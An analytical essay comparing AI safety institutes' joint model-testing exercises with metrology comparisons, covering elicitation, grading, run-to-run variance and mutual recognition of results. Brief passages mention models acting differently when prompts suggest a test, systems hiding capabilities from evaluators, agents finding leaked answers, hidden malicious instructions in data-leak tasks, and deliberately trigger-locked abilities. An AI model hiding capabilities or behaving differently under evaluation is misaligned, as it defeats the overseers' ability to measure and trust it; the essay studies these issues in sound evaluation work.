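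The United States is not listed as a participant in the multilingual and agent exercises, although the security tests used its version of Cybench, the harder counterpart to the larger puzzle set. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mentions no later joint exercise in its account of the Network's July 2026 meeting.

### Software settings

In the pilot's maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step before answering. These are their scores on both shared tests, in per cent:

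| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the maths gap to two software settings. One limits the length of the model's answer, and the other is the parser, the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the limit cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning, or the parser does not recognise the format of the answer, a correct solution counts as wrong.

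Only Singapore's score changed. It ended up 0.2 points from the US score, and both institutes had used the same eight worked examples. The UK's score remained 1.6 points below the US score, a gap of about 21 of the 1,319 questions in the standard GSM8K test.

Singapore AISI does not define the ± figures, but they match one standard uncertainty calculated from the number of questions. For the UK, √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319) gives 0.6 %. This uncertainty comes from the selection of questions. The UK and the US used the same questions, so most of it cancels in the difference between their scores, and the gap is probably real. If the two errors were independent, the expanded uncertainty of the difference would be 1.6 points, and the two results would be on the borderline of agreement. The UK's choice of worked examples may explain the gap.

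The agreement after the correction is weaker evidence than agreement between blind results would have been, because Singapore revised its software after seeing the other scores. Nobody had the same reason to look for faults in the British and American runs. In metrology this would be a pilot study, in which such corrections do no harm.

Settings that nobody varies on purpose can also affect results. In the security tests, Model E's average score on the 79-puzzle set fell by 39 % as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's results barely changed. Model F had also been set to ignore unlikely words, which may have kept its results stable. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this, but the detailed results show that it was Model E.

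### Prompts, tools and faulty tests

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving the prompt. The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's, about nine times the expanded uncertainty of the difference. Singapore's score was 4.2 points above the UK's.

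Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The UK measured how well the model reads with simple instructions, and the US measured how well it reads after a tester has worked on the prompt. No institute made a mistake, because these are different measurands, like the mass of a weight with and without the buoyancy correction. The institutes responded by reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better than any single score.

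More elaborate prompts do not always raise the score. In the security tests, two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning lowered Model E's success rate on the 79-puzzle set from 67.5 % to about 62 %. Model F's rate fell from 56.5 % to 55.6 % with one prompt and 50.8 % with the other. Prompts had no significant effect overall in the statistical model. Removing one of the two tools also had little effect on success, because the agents usually did the same work with the other, although they used many more tokens.

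Faults in the tests may have had a larger effect. In the logs, 40 % of Model F's failed attempts and 13 % of Model E's showed signs of a fault in the computing environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that run the same faulty copy of a test would agree on a score that is too low, just as metrology institutes that share a faulty formula would agree on a wrong value.

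### Randomness in the answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. On the 79-puzzle set, Model F solved 45 puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. An institute that counts a puzzle as solved after one success in ten will therefore report a higher score than one that averages the attempts. Using ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty of the average.

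The multilingual exercise and the fraud and leakage tests used a single run for each language and model. Before the multilingual exercise, Singapore did three runs in English and two in Japanese. Vij and colleagues considered these consistent enough but did not report the spread.

In the fraud and leakage tests, the larger model, Model A, passed an average of 46 % of tasks. With only 156 tasks, the number of tasks alone gives this score an expanded uncertainty of about 8 points. Model A's pass rate was 57.1 % in English and 47.4 % in Farsi. If the two results are independent, the 9.7-point gap is within its expanded uncertainty of about 11 points. Seah and colleagues therefore treat their figures only as indications.

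The French institute's section of the report gives Model A's English pass rate as 60 % instead of 57 %, although both figures come from the same run. The institute may have left out the tasks that graders had marked as impossible to judge.

### Translation

In the multilingual exercise, an average of 85.1 % of one model's answers and 73.7 % of the other's were acceptable. Most languages were slightly worse than English, and none was more than 10 to 15 points behind. When an English answer and its counterpart received different grades, a real difference between the answers caused the discrepancy in more than 80 % of cases, and the graders caused the rest.

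A real difference between answers can still come from the translation. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help copy them no longer described anything illegal. The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the others in Mandarin.

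Agents are harder still to test because testers have to translate parts of the software tools as well as the tasks. When a name changed in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool failed. Such failures can make a model look safe. The smaller model did about 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the data-leak tasks, and Canada's team suspects this was because it was less able to follow a hidden malicious instruction in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

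### Human and automated graders

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so the institutes also had another language model grade them. In the multilingual exercise, the model's grades differed from the human grades on more than 5 % of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 %, followed by Telugu at 15.0 % and Mandarin at 10.6 %.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show the effect on the score. The table covers 400 answers from each model to the same prompts:

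| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to humans | 319 (80 %) | 370 (93 %) |
| Acceptable according to the automated grader | 359 (90 %) | 389 (97 %) |
| Rejected by humans but accepted by the automated grader | 40 | 19 |
| Accepted by humans but rejected by the automated grader | 0 | 0 |

Changing the grader raised Model 1's score by ten points on the same answers and shrank the gap between the models from 12.75 to 7.5 points. Across the exercise, graders disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The automated grader often accepted these answers.

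The human grades are an uncertain reference too. Most languages had few graders and little cross-checking. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The graders could also see which model wrote an answer and what the automated grader had decided. Japan's institute recommended hiding both. In the agent exercise, Singapore moved the automated verdicts to a separate sheet.

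Agents are harder to grade because graders must judge their actions as well as their final answers. Two automated graders disagreed with humans on about 23 % and 28 % of tasks on average. They were more lenient than humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute could not correct their grades with one fixed adjustment.

### Agreed practice and open questions in 2026

The Network completed its first guidance on best practice around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, it is meant mainly for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models, and it builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2. It covers four topics:

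1. Defining the purpose of a test and choosing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to suit it.
2. Making results comparable, through the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them.
3. Improving elicitation step by step until the test measures what its purpose requires.
4. Running the test, keeping logs and finding faults in the software.

The second and fourth topics address the causes of the gap in the maths test, and the third addresses the gap in the reading test. The guidance resembles the general part of a comparison protocol, but following it does not show that two institutes would get the same result. They would still have to run the same test independently and publish the difference between their results.

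Members also published papers on questions they had not settled. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. France's institute recommended that testers with limited time first ask which decision a result will inform, then start with quick tests to see whether a closer look is worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding material that could help someone cause harm, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons. Withholding such questions also keeps them out of developers' training data.

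The Network next plans to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents. In its own exercises, it found more ways for results to differ with agents than in any other area, and no two institutes have yet published side-by-side scores for the same agent test.

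## Using an AI model as the travelling standard

The AI institutes used language models as the travelling standards in their joint exercises. How well a model works as one depends mainly on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

### A file that does not wear out

Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model exactly. The recipient confirms the copy by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if a single digit of the file differs. The pilot institute can therefore send the model to every participant on the same day, without a ring, customs documents or drift correction. Bottles of cacao powder also let everyone measure at once, but unlike copies of a file, they differ slightly from one another.

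Each institute still has to run the file, and identical requests to a running model can produce different answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this. The software normally picks each word at random, using the probabilities that the model calculates. Servers also process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter those probabilities.

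Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on agents. They gave three models the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public test, and repeated each of twelve set-ups ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, did not make the scores steadier. *AgentLens* (2026) found similar variation in a model that its testers ran on their own machines. Five identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

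This scatter averages out if the runs are independent, unlike the slow noise of a Zener voltage standard. To have an 80 % chance of detecting a true difference δ between two average scores, at the usual 5 % level, each side needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/δ²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s = 1.5 points, that means 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes the same two figures from the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues.

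Repetition does not remove errors in how an institute installs the model. The July 2026 guidance from the Network (NAAIMES), *Best Practice*, lists several such errors, including software bugs, the wrong template for formatting the conversation, and quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. It advises testers to check their first results against published scores and investigate large discrepancies. In a blind comparison this check would bias the results, because an institute would look for faults when its score was low and stop looking once the score matched.

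A safer check could use the method of Chauvin and colleagues, who send a model a single letter and record the probabilities it gives for the next word. A pilot could circulate a few such probabilities along with the weights. Each participant could then test its installation without learning anything about the expected score.

### Models that change on the company's servers

Companies keep the weights of many leading models private and let customers send requests over the internet. If institutes use such a model as the travelling standard, they all measure an object that stays with its manufacturer, who can alter it at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that customers might face, including further training, quantisation, replacement by a smaller model that imitates the original, and new standing instructions.

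To find out how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter request every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) at ten providers. They compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two providers replied to their questions but would not share details, so nobody has confirmed the changes independently.

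If changes came at that rate everywhere, an endpoint would have about a 3 % chance of changing during a two-week comparison and a 72 % chance during the eighteen months that CIPM allows for circulation. But the rate varies widely. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and nine changes at Fireworks' 14. The company serving a model is not always its developer, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. An institute that rents access to an open-weight model instead of running its own copy therefore loses much of the advantage of fixed weights.

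The pilot can monitor a hosted model far more closely than a gauge block, since a year of hourly requests costs about 14 cents at the prices that Chauvin and colleagues used. But the test detects a change without showing how much it affected the score. The pilot also cannot apply a drift correction, because a hosted model changes in jumps. It would have to discard the results from before or after the jump, or ask some institutes to repeat their measurements. The test also needs a provider that reveals the probabilities, and only 23 % of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large gateway revealed them.

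### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

An AI model can score higher on a test if its training data included the tasks or answers, whereas a gauge block has the same length whether or not its manufacturer knew how an institute would measure it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, cites evidence that some frequently tested models solve SWE-bench Verified tasks partly from memory.

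A leak into the training data usually raises every institute's score, so it can leave the differences between institutes almost unchanged. But if one institute lets an agent search the internet and the agent finds the answers, only that institute's score rises, which changes the differences.

The first kind of leak can be avoided when the weights are fixed, because a task written after training ended cannot be in the training data. With a hosted model, later training could still include the task, and every run sends the task to the company's servers. One protection is to withhold the tasks from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that does this by testing models itself on withheld data. In a comparison between institutes, at least some tasks have to be shared, because every participant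 needs a copy.

Models can also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. NAAIMES warns that this could keep results from carrying over to real use, and that a model's written reasoning may not mention the test even when it affects the answer. In a comparison, institutes that word their prompts differently may give the model different cues. Nobody has a coefficient to correct for this effect, as BIPM does for the effect of air pressure on a Zener's voltage.

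### What exactly the institutes measure

The score can refer to at least three quantities:

| Quantity | What the protocol has to fix | Why two careful institutes may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Score on these tasks with these settings | Tasks, prompts, tools, settings and grading | Random variation between runs |
| Score on similar tasks with these settings | The same, plus how to choose the tasks | Also the choice of tasks |
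| The most the model can do on such tasks | The kind of task and the grading | Also the skill and effort that go into elicitation |

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical method published in February 2026, separates the first two, calling them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The usual uncertainty, calculated from the number of questions, is appropriate for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are a fixed set rather than a random sample.

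The first quantity resembles hardness, which metrologists define by a procedure. On the Rockwell scales, hardness depends on how deep a tip of prescribed shape sinks into a metal under a prescribed force. A different tip gives a different scale, and neither scale is more correct. Institutes can compare hardness because they agree on the procedure, and they could compare scores if they agreed on a procedure for those too.

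When a government asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it usually cares about the third quantity, which depends heavily on the software around the model. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 % of the tasks with a minimal set of tools and 34.9 % with a more elaborate set, at the same temperature. An institute that had tried only the elaborate tools would have underestimated the model's success rate by almost half.

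The score also depends on the number of attempts. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 % of the tasks on an average attempt. Averaged over the tasks, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded was 52.9 %, and the chance that all five did was 15.5 %. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological risks, gives a similar example, a hypothetical model that averages 47.3 % but reaches 68.8 % in its best run, after a small change in how the prompt frames the question.

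A better balance brings a measured mass closer to a value that the definition of the kilogram fixes. Better prompts and tools can raise an AI model's score repeatedly, but testers have no definition that would show when the search for improvements is complete. The score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do. A genuine success shows that the model can solve a task, but a failure may result from the tester's choice of prompts or tools.

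If AI testing followed CIPM's practice of letting each institute use its own method, institutes would choose their own prompts. NAAIMES wants grading to be the same in every case but lets the treatment of prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. A comparison whose protocol fixes everything tests whether institutes can carry out the same procedure. If the protocol leaves elicitation to the institutes, the comparison also tests their skill, but their scores may differ even if nobody makes a mistake.

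Elicitation also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. NAAIMES advises testers to adjust their prompts on one part of a test and report the score on another, typically 20–30 % of the tasks. If 50 of 200 tasks remain, the expanded uncertainty of a score near 45 %, as a measure of ability on similar tasks, rises from 7 to 14 points. The pilot would have to fix the split so that all institutes report scores on the same tasks.

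Published scores seldom make clear which quantity they describe. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 % of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5 % threshold in 51.9 % of cases. Different settings are the obvious explanation, but readers usually cannot check this, because 96.5 % of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Such disagreements are therefore poor evidence of how competent the testers are.

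### Three institutes and 200 tasks

Suppose institutes A, B and C each run the same open-weight model once on the same 200 tasks and report scores of 42 %, 45 % and 61 % respectively. Each calculates its standard uncertainty with the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/200) for a score p, and gets about 3.5 percentage points.

The weighted mean is 49.4 %, and the chi-squared total is 17.4. This exceeds the limit of 5.99 for three institutes, so the results fail the consistency test. The largest consistent subset, A and B, gives a reference value of 43.5 %, with a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points. C deviates from this value by 17.5 points, with U = 8.5 points, so C appears to have made a mistake.

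That conclusion is reasonable if all three institutes agreed to use the same prompts, tools and settings. But if they wanted to know the most the model can do, C may be the only one that measured it well, in which case the method has discarded the best result. The median, 45 %, has the same weakness. The random-effects mean, about 49 %, is a score that no institute obtained, and it estimates neither the model's score under shared settings nor the most it can do.

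Poor elicitation resembles the incomplete extraction that may have lowered several results in the lead-in-wine comparison. Poor elicitation biases results in one direction, whereas the usual statistical models assume that the institutes' errors average zero.

C's high score could still be wrong. Relative to 43.5 %, it amounts to 35 more solved tasks out of the 113 that the model would otherwise have failed, and several things could account for them:

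| Explanation | How it could produce 61 % | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | C's prompts and tools let the model solve 35 more tasks | A and B rerun C's set-up |
| Leaked answers | The agent found 35 answers online or in files left on the test computer | Read the logs |
| Lenient grading | C's grader accepted 31 % of wrong answers | Regrade C's answers with another grader |
| Overfitted prompts | C adjusted its prompts on the same 200 tasks | Run C's prompts on new tasks |

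We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these explanations is correct. The grading fault is quite plausible. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested automated graders on a model's answers to questions about solar cells, 20.4 % of which were correct. A grader with the answer key reported 20.1 %. Two smaller graders without it reported 48.4 % and 62.1 %, and the better of them accepted 46 % of wrong answers. A test's own scoring rules can be just as faulty. *The Horizon Gap* mentions an agent test that counted empty responses as successes.

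Grading is also the easiest part to compare, because the answers can be sent without the model. For *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about computer programs, researchers regraded the same 900 stored answers from nine models. Regrading with the same automated grader changed no model's score by more than 1.15 points. A different grader raised the scores by 1.21 to 6.67 points, although the three best models kept their order. Stored answers do not vary from run to run, so they make a better travelling standard for grading than a live model.

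### Errors that the institutes share

The calculation above treats the three results as independent, but all three institutes used the same tasks. As in the Network's maths test, the error from the choice of tasks largely cancels in the differences between institutes, which leaves the variation between runs.

The data of Bjarnason and colleagues indicate its size. Devstral-2 scored 63.5 % on 500 tasks, for which the usual formula gives a standard uncertainty of 2.2 points, but its ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. For some other set-ups the two figures were closer together. If the variation between runs makes up half of the 3.5 points in the invented example, or about 1.8 points, the results change as follows:

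- The chi-squared total rises from 17.4 to 64, so the disagreement is much clearer than it seemed.
- The expanded uncertainty of the difference between A and B falls from 9.9 to 5.1 points. Their gap of 3 points still passes.
- If each institute averages ten runs, the expanded uncertainty falls to 1.6 points, and A and B disagree as well. No two of the three results are then consistent.

Ignoring the shared tasks therefore makes the institutes look more consistent than they are. It also makes the reference value look too certain if the institutes want to know how the model would do on similar tasks. Averaging A's and B's results does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so the reference value of 43.5 % has a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points, not the 2.5 points calculated by ignoring the shared tasks.

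NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation within each question, and has applied one to 22 AI models' results on three tests. These statistical models need extra assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data. For a comparison between institutes, the model would also need a term for the institute. The Network's analysis of its computer security tests had no such term.

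### Alternatives to a consensus value

The institutes could publish only the differences between pairs, with no reference value, as the thermometry comparison CCT-K3 did. The report would give B minus A as 3 points, C minus A as 19 and C minus B as 16. This avoids presenting the majority as correct. This approach suits a fixed procedure, where any difference is a fault at one of the two institutes, but it doesn't answer the question about the model's abilities.

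**The best verified score** would be the reference value. C would hand over its prompts, tools and logs, and A and B would look for leaks and rerun the set-up. If they also got about 61 %, that would become the reference value, and A's deviation of −19 points would measure how far it had underestimated the model. This method suits a quantity that testers can easily underestimate.

The highest of several noisy results is usually too high, though. If ten institutes used equally good set-ups and their scores varied by 1.8 points from run to run, the best would exceed the true score by about 2.8 points on average. The reference value should therefore come from the reruns, not the winning score. The method also rewards institutes for overlooking leaks, so its reliability depends on how well the results are checked. The winner may also have missed tasks that the model can solve. If A or B had solved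 eight tasks that C had not, the three together would have shown that the model can solve 130 tasks, or 65 %.

The pilot could circulate a model whose abilities it already knows. In gas analysis, the pilot can weigh the gases that go into a cylinder and so knows the composition before anyone measures it. An AI institute acting as pilot could similarly train a model to solve certain tasks only when the prompt contains a particular phrase or the model has a particular tool. The comparison would then show which participants found those abilities.

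Chauvin and colleagues did something related on a small scale. They altered five open-weight models in known ways, by further training, deleting weights or adding noise, and used the resulting 290 variants to test methods of detecting changes. Building in an ability with a known score is harder, because the effects of training can spread to other tasks and the model may solve some of the hidden tasks without the key. A deliberately locked ability may also be easier or harder to bring out than one that an ordinary model fails to show. A built model would therefore be a good test of whether institutes can find a known ability, but weaker evidence that they can find an unknown one.

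A consensus value works as the reference for scores under a fixed procedure, once the institutes account for the shared tasks. For maximum ability, the best verified score seems the most suitable reference, since any large disagreement would require the same checks anyway.

### Release dates and report dates

Because the model's weights are fixed, every institute can start at once, which removes the slowest part of many metrology comparisons. A test of 200 tasks might take two weeks. The whole comparison would still take about 13 months, because CIPM allows six weeks for reporting results and the mass committee's timetable allows about 11 months for drafting and approval.

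Developers replace models faster than that. Version numbers date Devstral Small, the Mistral coding model that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, to May 2025, and Devstral-2, which Bjarnason and colleagues tested, to December. DeepSeek had replaced its March 2025 version of V3 with V3.1 by August. A 13-month comparison would report on a model with at least one successor, and a comparison at the usual pace of metrology would report on a model that few people still used.

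A comparison can still be useful after its model is outdated, because a degree of equivalence describes the institute rather than the particular object it measured. Zinc's freezing point does not change, so an institute that could measure it in 2017 faces the same task today. A new AI model, however, may need different prompts and tools, and the old tasks may be too easy to distinguish good testers from poor ones. The result of one comparison therefore supports claims about other models only for a short time, mainly for skills that carry over, such as grading and running the software correctly.

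Old model weights are better than any metal block for checking whether an institute's own measurements have changed. The institute can keep the file, rerun the same tasks years later and compare the new average score with the earlier one. Since neither the model nor the tasks have changed, any difference beyond the variation between runs comes from the institute's software, hardware or grading.

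## What AI institutes would need to accept each other's results

A regulator in Brazil can accept PTB's certificate without having the steel weight measured again. The equivalent for AI would be to accept another institute's test report instead of running one's own test. In an invented example, UK AISI tests a new model and reports that it solves 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, could rely on that figure when it checks whether the developer has met its legal duties. The developer could then give one institute access to the model instead of several. A Canadian ministry considering buying the model could ask for the report instead of paying for a test.

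Institutes could safely accept each other's findings of danger long before their findings of safety. If UK AISI finds that a model can break into a server, it can hand over the log, and the AI Office can repeat the attack. If UK AISI finds that the model cannot do it, the AI Office has to trust that the testers tried hard enough, because a model can also fail because it was poorly elicited. But developers and buyers would mostly want recognition for findings of safety.

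### Proposals and official commitments

*Safer together*, an article from the think tank The Future Society, proposed mutual recognition shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. A model tested by one institute would gain credibility throughout the Network, which would save resources and spare developers repeated tests. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the AI Office and UK AISI could, among other measures, recognise each other's results, accredit evaluation developers in a common way, and set a policy on which institute tests which systems.

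Governments have promised less than mutual recognition. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, members planned to work towards common testing practices and perhaps to share domestic results "as appropriate". According to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024), the American and British institutes agreed to run joint tests and consider staff exchanges. The article mentions no commitment to accept each other's results.

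The closest official wording is in the statement Britain and Canada made when they renewed their partnership in October 2026, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The two governments plan interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", which refers to security practices, not test results. They will also explore coordinated evaluations.

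Pressure for recognition may grow if testing becomes compulsory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing. If each country then required its own test, developers would face the same problem as the exporters who had to calibrate their instruments again for American regulators.

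Institutes could also rely on accreditation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes an indicator for whether a country's accreditation body has signed one of the international recognition arrangements. Singapore also expects, under its framework, to have an accreditation mechanism eventually, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). An accreditor can check whether a laboratory has trained staff and follows its procedures. But accreditation in calibration rests on national standards that institutes have compared, and AI testing has no such standards yet.

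### The value of a second test

Repeating tests helps find mistakes, though the proposals treat it mainly as a burden. The faulty settings behind Singapore's first maths score came to light because the British and American institutes had run the same test. Like metrology institutes, AI institutes would have to repeat some of each other's tests so that they could accept other results without repeating the work.

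There may also be little duplication to remove. Thurnherr and colleagues counted 16 models that UK AISI had evaluated by March 2025, and found none that the AI Office had evaluated. They would deliberately keep some duplication by having both institutes interpret the same results when the methods are uncertain. *Safer together* itself warns that institutes relying on one another in critical areas could suffer badly if a political change ended the cooperation.

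Recognition would also affect some countries more than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, and finds no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three joint exercises, though the documents do not show whether they chose this. A country in that position could accept results but not check them. In the agent exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry that relied on another institute's report might get the weakest evidence for Kiswahili, one of the languages it cares about most.

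### Which institutional parts exist

Recognition in metrology depends on several institutions, most of which have no counterpart in AI testing as of late 2026:

| Part | Metrology institutes | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of what each can measure, and how well | More than 26,000 claims in one database | Apparently none |
| Peer review and visits | Regional experts review each claim and may visit | Shared code and logs in the first joint exercise; talks about staff exchanges |
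| Quality system | Required, and reviewed by the region | Common guidance, with no check that anyone follows it |
| Blind reporting, with no withdrawal of bad results | Required in key comparisons | Not used in the published exercises |
| Public removal of unsupported claims | Greying out or deletion | No claims to remove |

AI institutes publish reports about models, and the British institute also publishes testing software. A capability claim would instead describe what an institute can measure and with what uncertainty. One entry might read: "share of a fixed set of 200 to 500 software-repair tasks that an open-weight model solves with prescribed tools, averaged over ten runs, with an expanded uncertainty of 2 percentage points". Other institutes could test such a claim, and a regulator could see that it does not cover areas such as chemical weapons or models that run only on a company's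 servers.

Reviewers would need common criteria. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, resources, independence and openness, but it applies to individual evaluations, not to an institute's general competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that none of the eight African evaluations it could assess documented all these conditions, and added that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A quality system would be easier to adopt because ISO/IEC 17025 already covers testing laboratories as well as calibration laboratories, although assessors would have to decide what it requires for testing a language model.

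According to BIPM, a CIPM task group is responsible for seeking collaboration with AI safety bodies and preparing guidance on traceability, uncertainty and bias. At a workshop for directors of national metrology institutes, an expert from France's LNE spoke about certifying AI models (BIPM, *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*, 2024).

Blind reporting would take AI institutes almost no effort. Each could publish a checksum of its results file before anyone exchanged scores. If the file included the full logs, nobody could guess the score from the checksum, and others could detect any later change to the file. This would also close a gap in metrology's rules, because the pilot institute would have to commit to its own result before seeing the others.

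The rule against withdrawal might be harder to accept. An institute whose government wants to promote it as a leading tester has a strong reason to avoid a permanent public record of a bad result.

### Why the joint exercises resemble pilot studies

The Network's exercises had the same purpose as a pilot study, which CIPM treats as a trial or training exercise. Singapore AISI explains that members documented their settings to compare approaches and discuss how differences in method affected the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* describes the multilingual exercise as partly intended to make testing more consistent.

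The exercises also had looser rules than a key comparison. Institutes could correct their software after seeing each other's scores, and they did not calculate degrees of equivalence. Those rules were sensible for learning how to test, but the exercises do not show how far an institute's next result will be from the others', just as a pilot study alone does not normally support a capability claim.

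The AI institutes cannot easily decide afterwards that the exercises counted. A metrology institute that joins the CIPM arrangement can use results from earlier comparisons as evidence, but not if it took part under the looser rules of a pilot study. It must also agree to pilot-study mode before the measurements start, so it cannot choose the mode once it knows how well it did.

In the arrangement's first years, metrology institutes used a more lenient standard called "provisional equivalence". By that standard, the final maths scores might support a narrow claim by the American and Singaporean institutes that they can run a fixed question-and-answer test on an open-weight model. The scores would not support claims about agents, dangerous capabilities or the most a model can do, which are the areas where governments most need results.

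### Agreement on one model and the next

Some differences between AI institutes may appear only when they test a more capable model, just as some thermometer errors appear only when laboratories measure a long gauge block.

Suppose institutes A and B test agents on the same 100 difficult tasks. A stops each attempt after one hour and B after ten. The current model solves 20 tasks, all within an hour, so both institutes report 20 %. The next model solves 60 tasks within ten hours, but only 35 of them within the first hour, so B reports 60 % and A reports 35 %. The institutes' comparison on the first model was blind and carefully run, but it could not reveal this discrepancy because the extra time did not change that model's score.

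A protocol could specify the time limit, but only if its writers foresaw that the limit would matter. Other settings could matter in the same way, such as how much text an agent can keep in memory or which tools it can use. A newer model might also be better at hiding what it can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even compulsory evaluation is not enough if a system can hide its capabilities from evaluators. In that case, all the institutes might agree on a score that is too low.

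If institutes agree on one model, that is decent evidence that they would agree on similar or weaker models tested in the same way, but poor evidence that they would agree on a much stronger one. The models that matter most for safety are usually stronger than any that institutes have compared. A capability claim would therefore need an upper limit, such as the score of the strongest model in the supporting comparison, and institutes would have to run a new comparison when models exceeded that limit.

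### Secret tests and unequal access

Metrologists can publish almost everything about a gauge block, but AI institutes want to keep some tests secret to prevent misuse and leaks into training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the American institute. Scale's head of policy argues that governments need tests that no model has seen.

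Institutes can share a test with each other while withholding it from developers, but each additional holder makes a leak more likely. Britain and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to that partnership: Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Recognition of the most sensitive tests would probably start in such a group and might never extend to the whole Network.

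Access to the models is also unequal. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) cites a count of 59 notable AI models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. UK AISI therefore depends on American companies and their government for access. According to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, but reversed that request in October 2026.

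An institute without early access to a model has the most to gain from another institute's report and is the least able to check it. If both institutes tested the same open-weight model, they could learn whether they test equally well, but not whether the company gave the institute with early access the same version it later released.

### Legal duties and changing mandates

Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the AI Office monitors compliance with rules and investigates infringements, while UK AISI does neither. If the AI Office acted against a developer based on a UK AISI report, it might have to defend a test it had not run and whose details it could not disclose. Developers might also give UK AISI less access if they expected its findings to reach an enforcement body.

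Few governments have said how accurate a result must be. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found that they tend to name testing mechanisms without stating thresholds. A buyer of gauge blocks can compare an institute's uncertainty with a tolerance, but a regulator without a threshold cannot tell whether a 5-point difference between two institutes matters.

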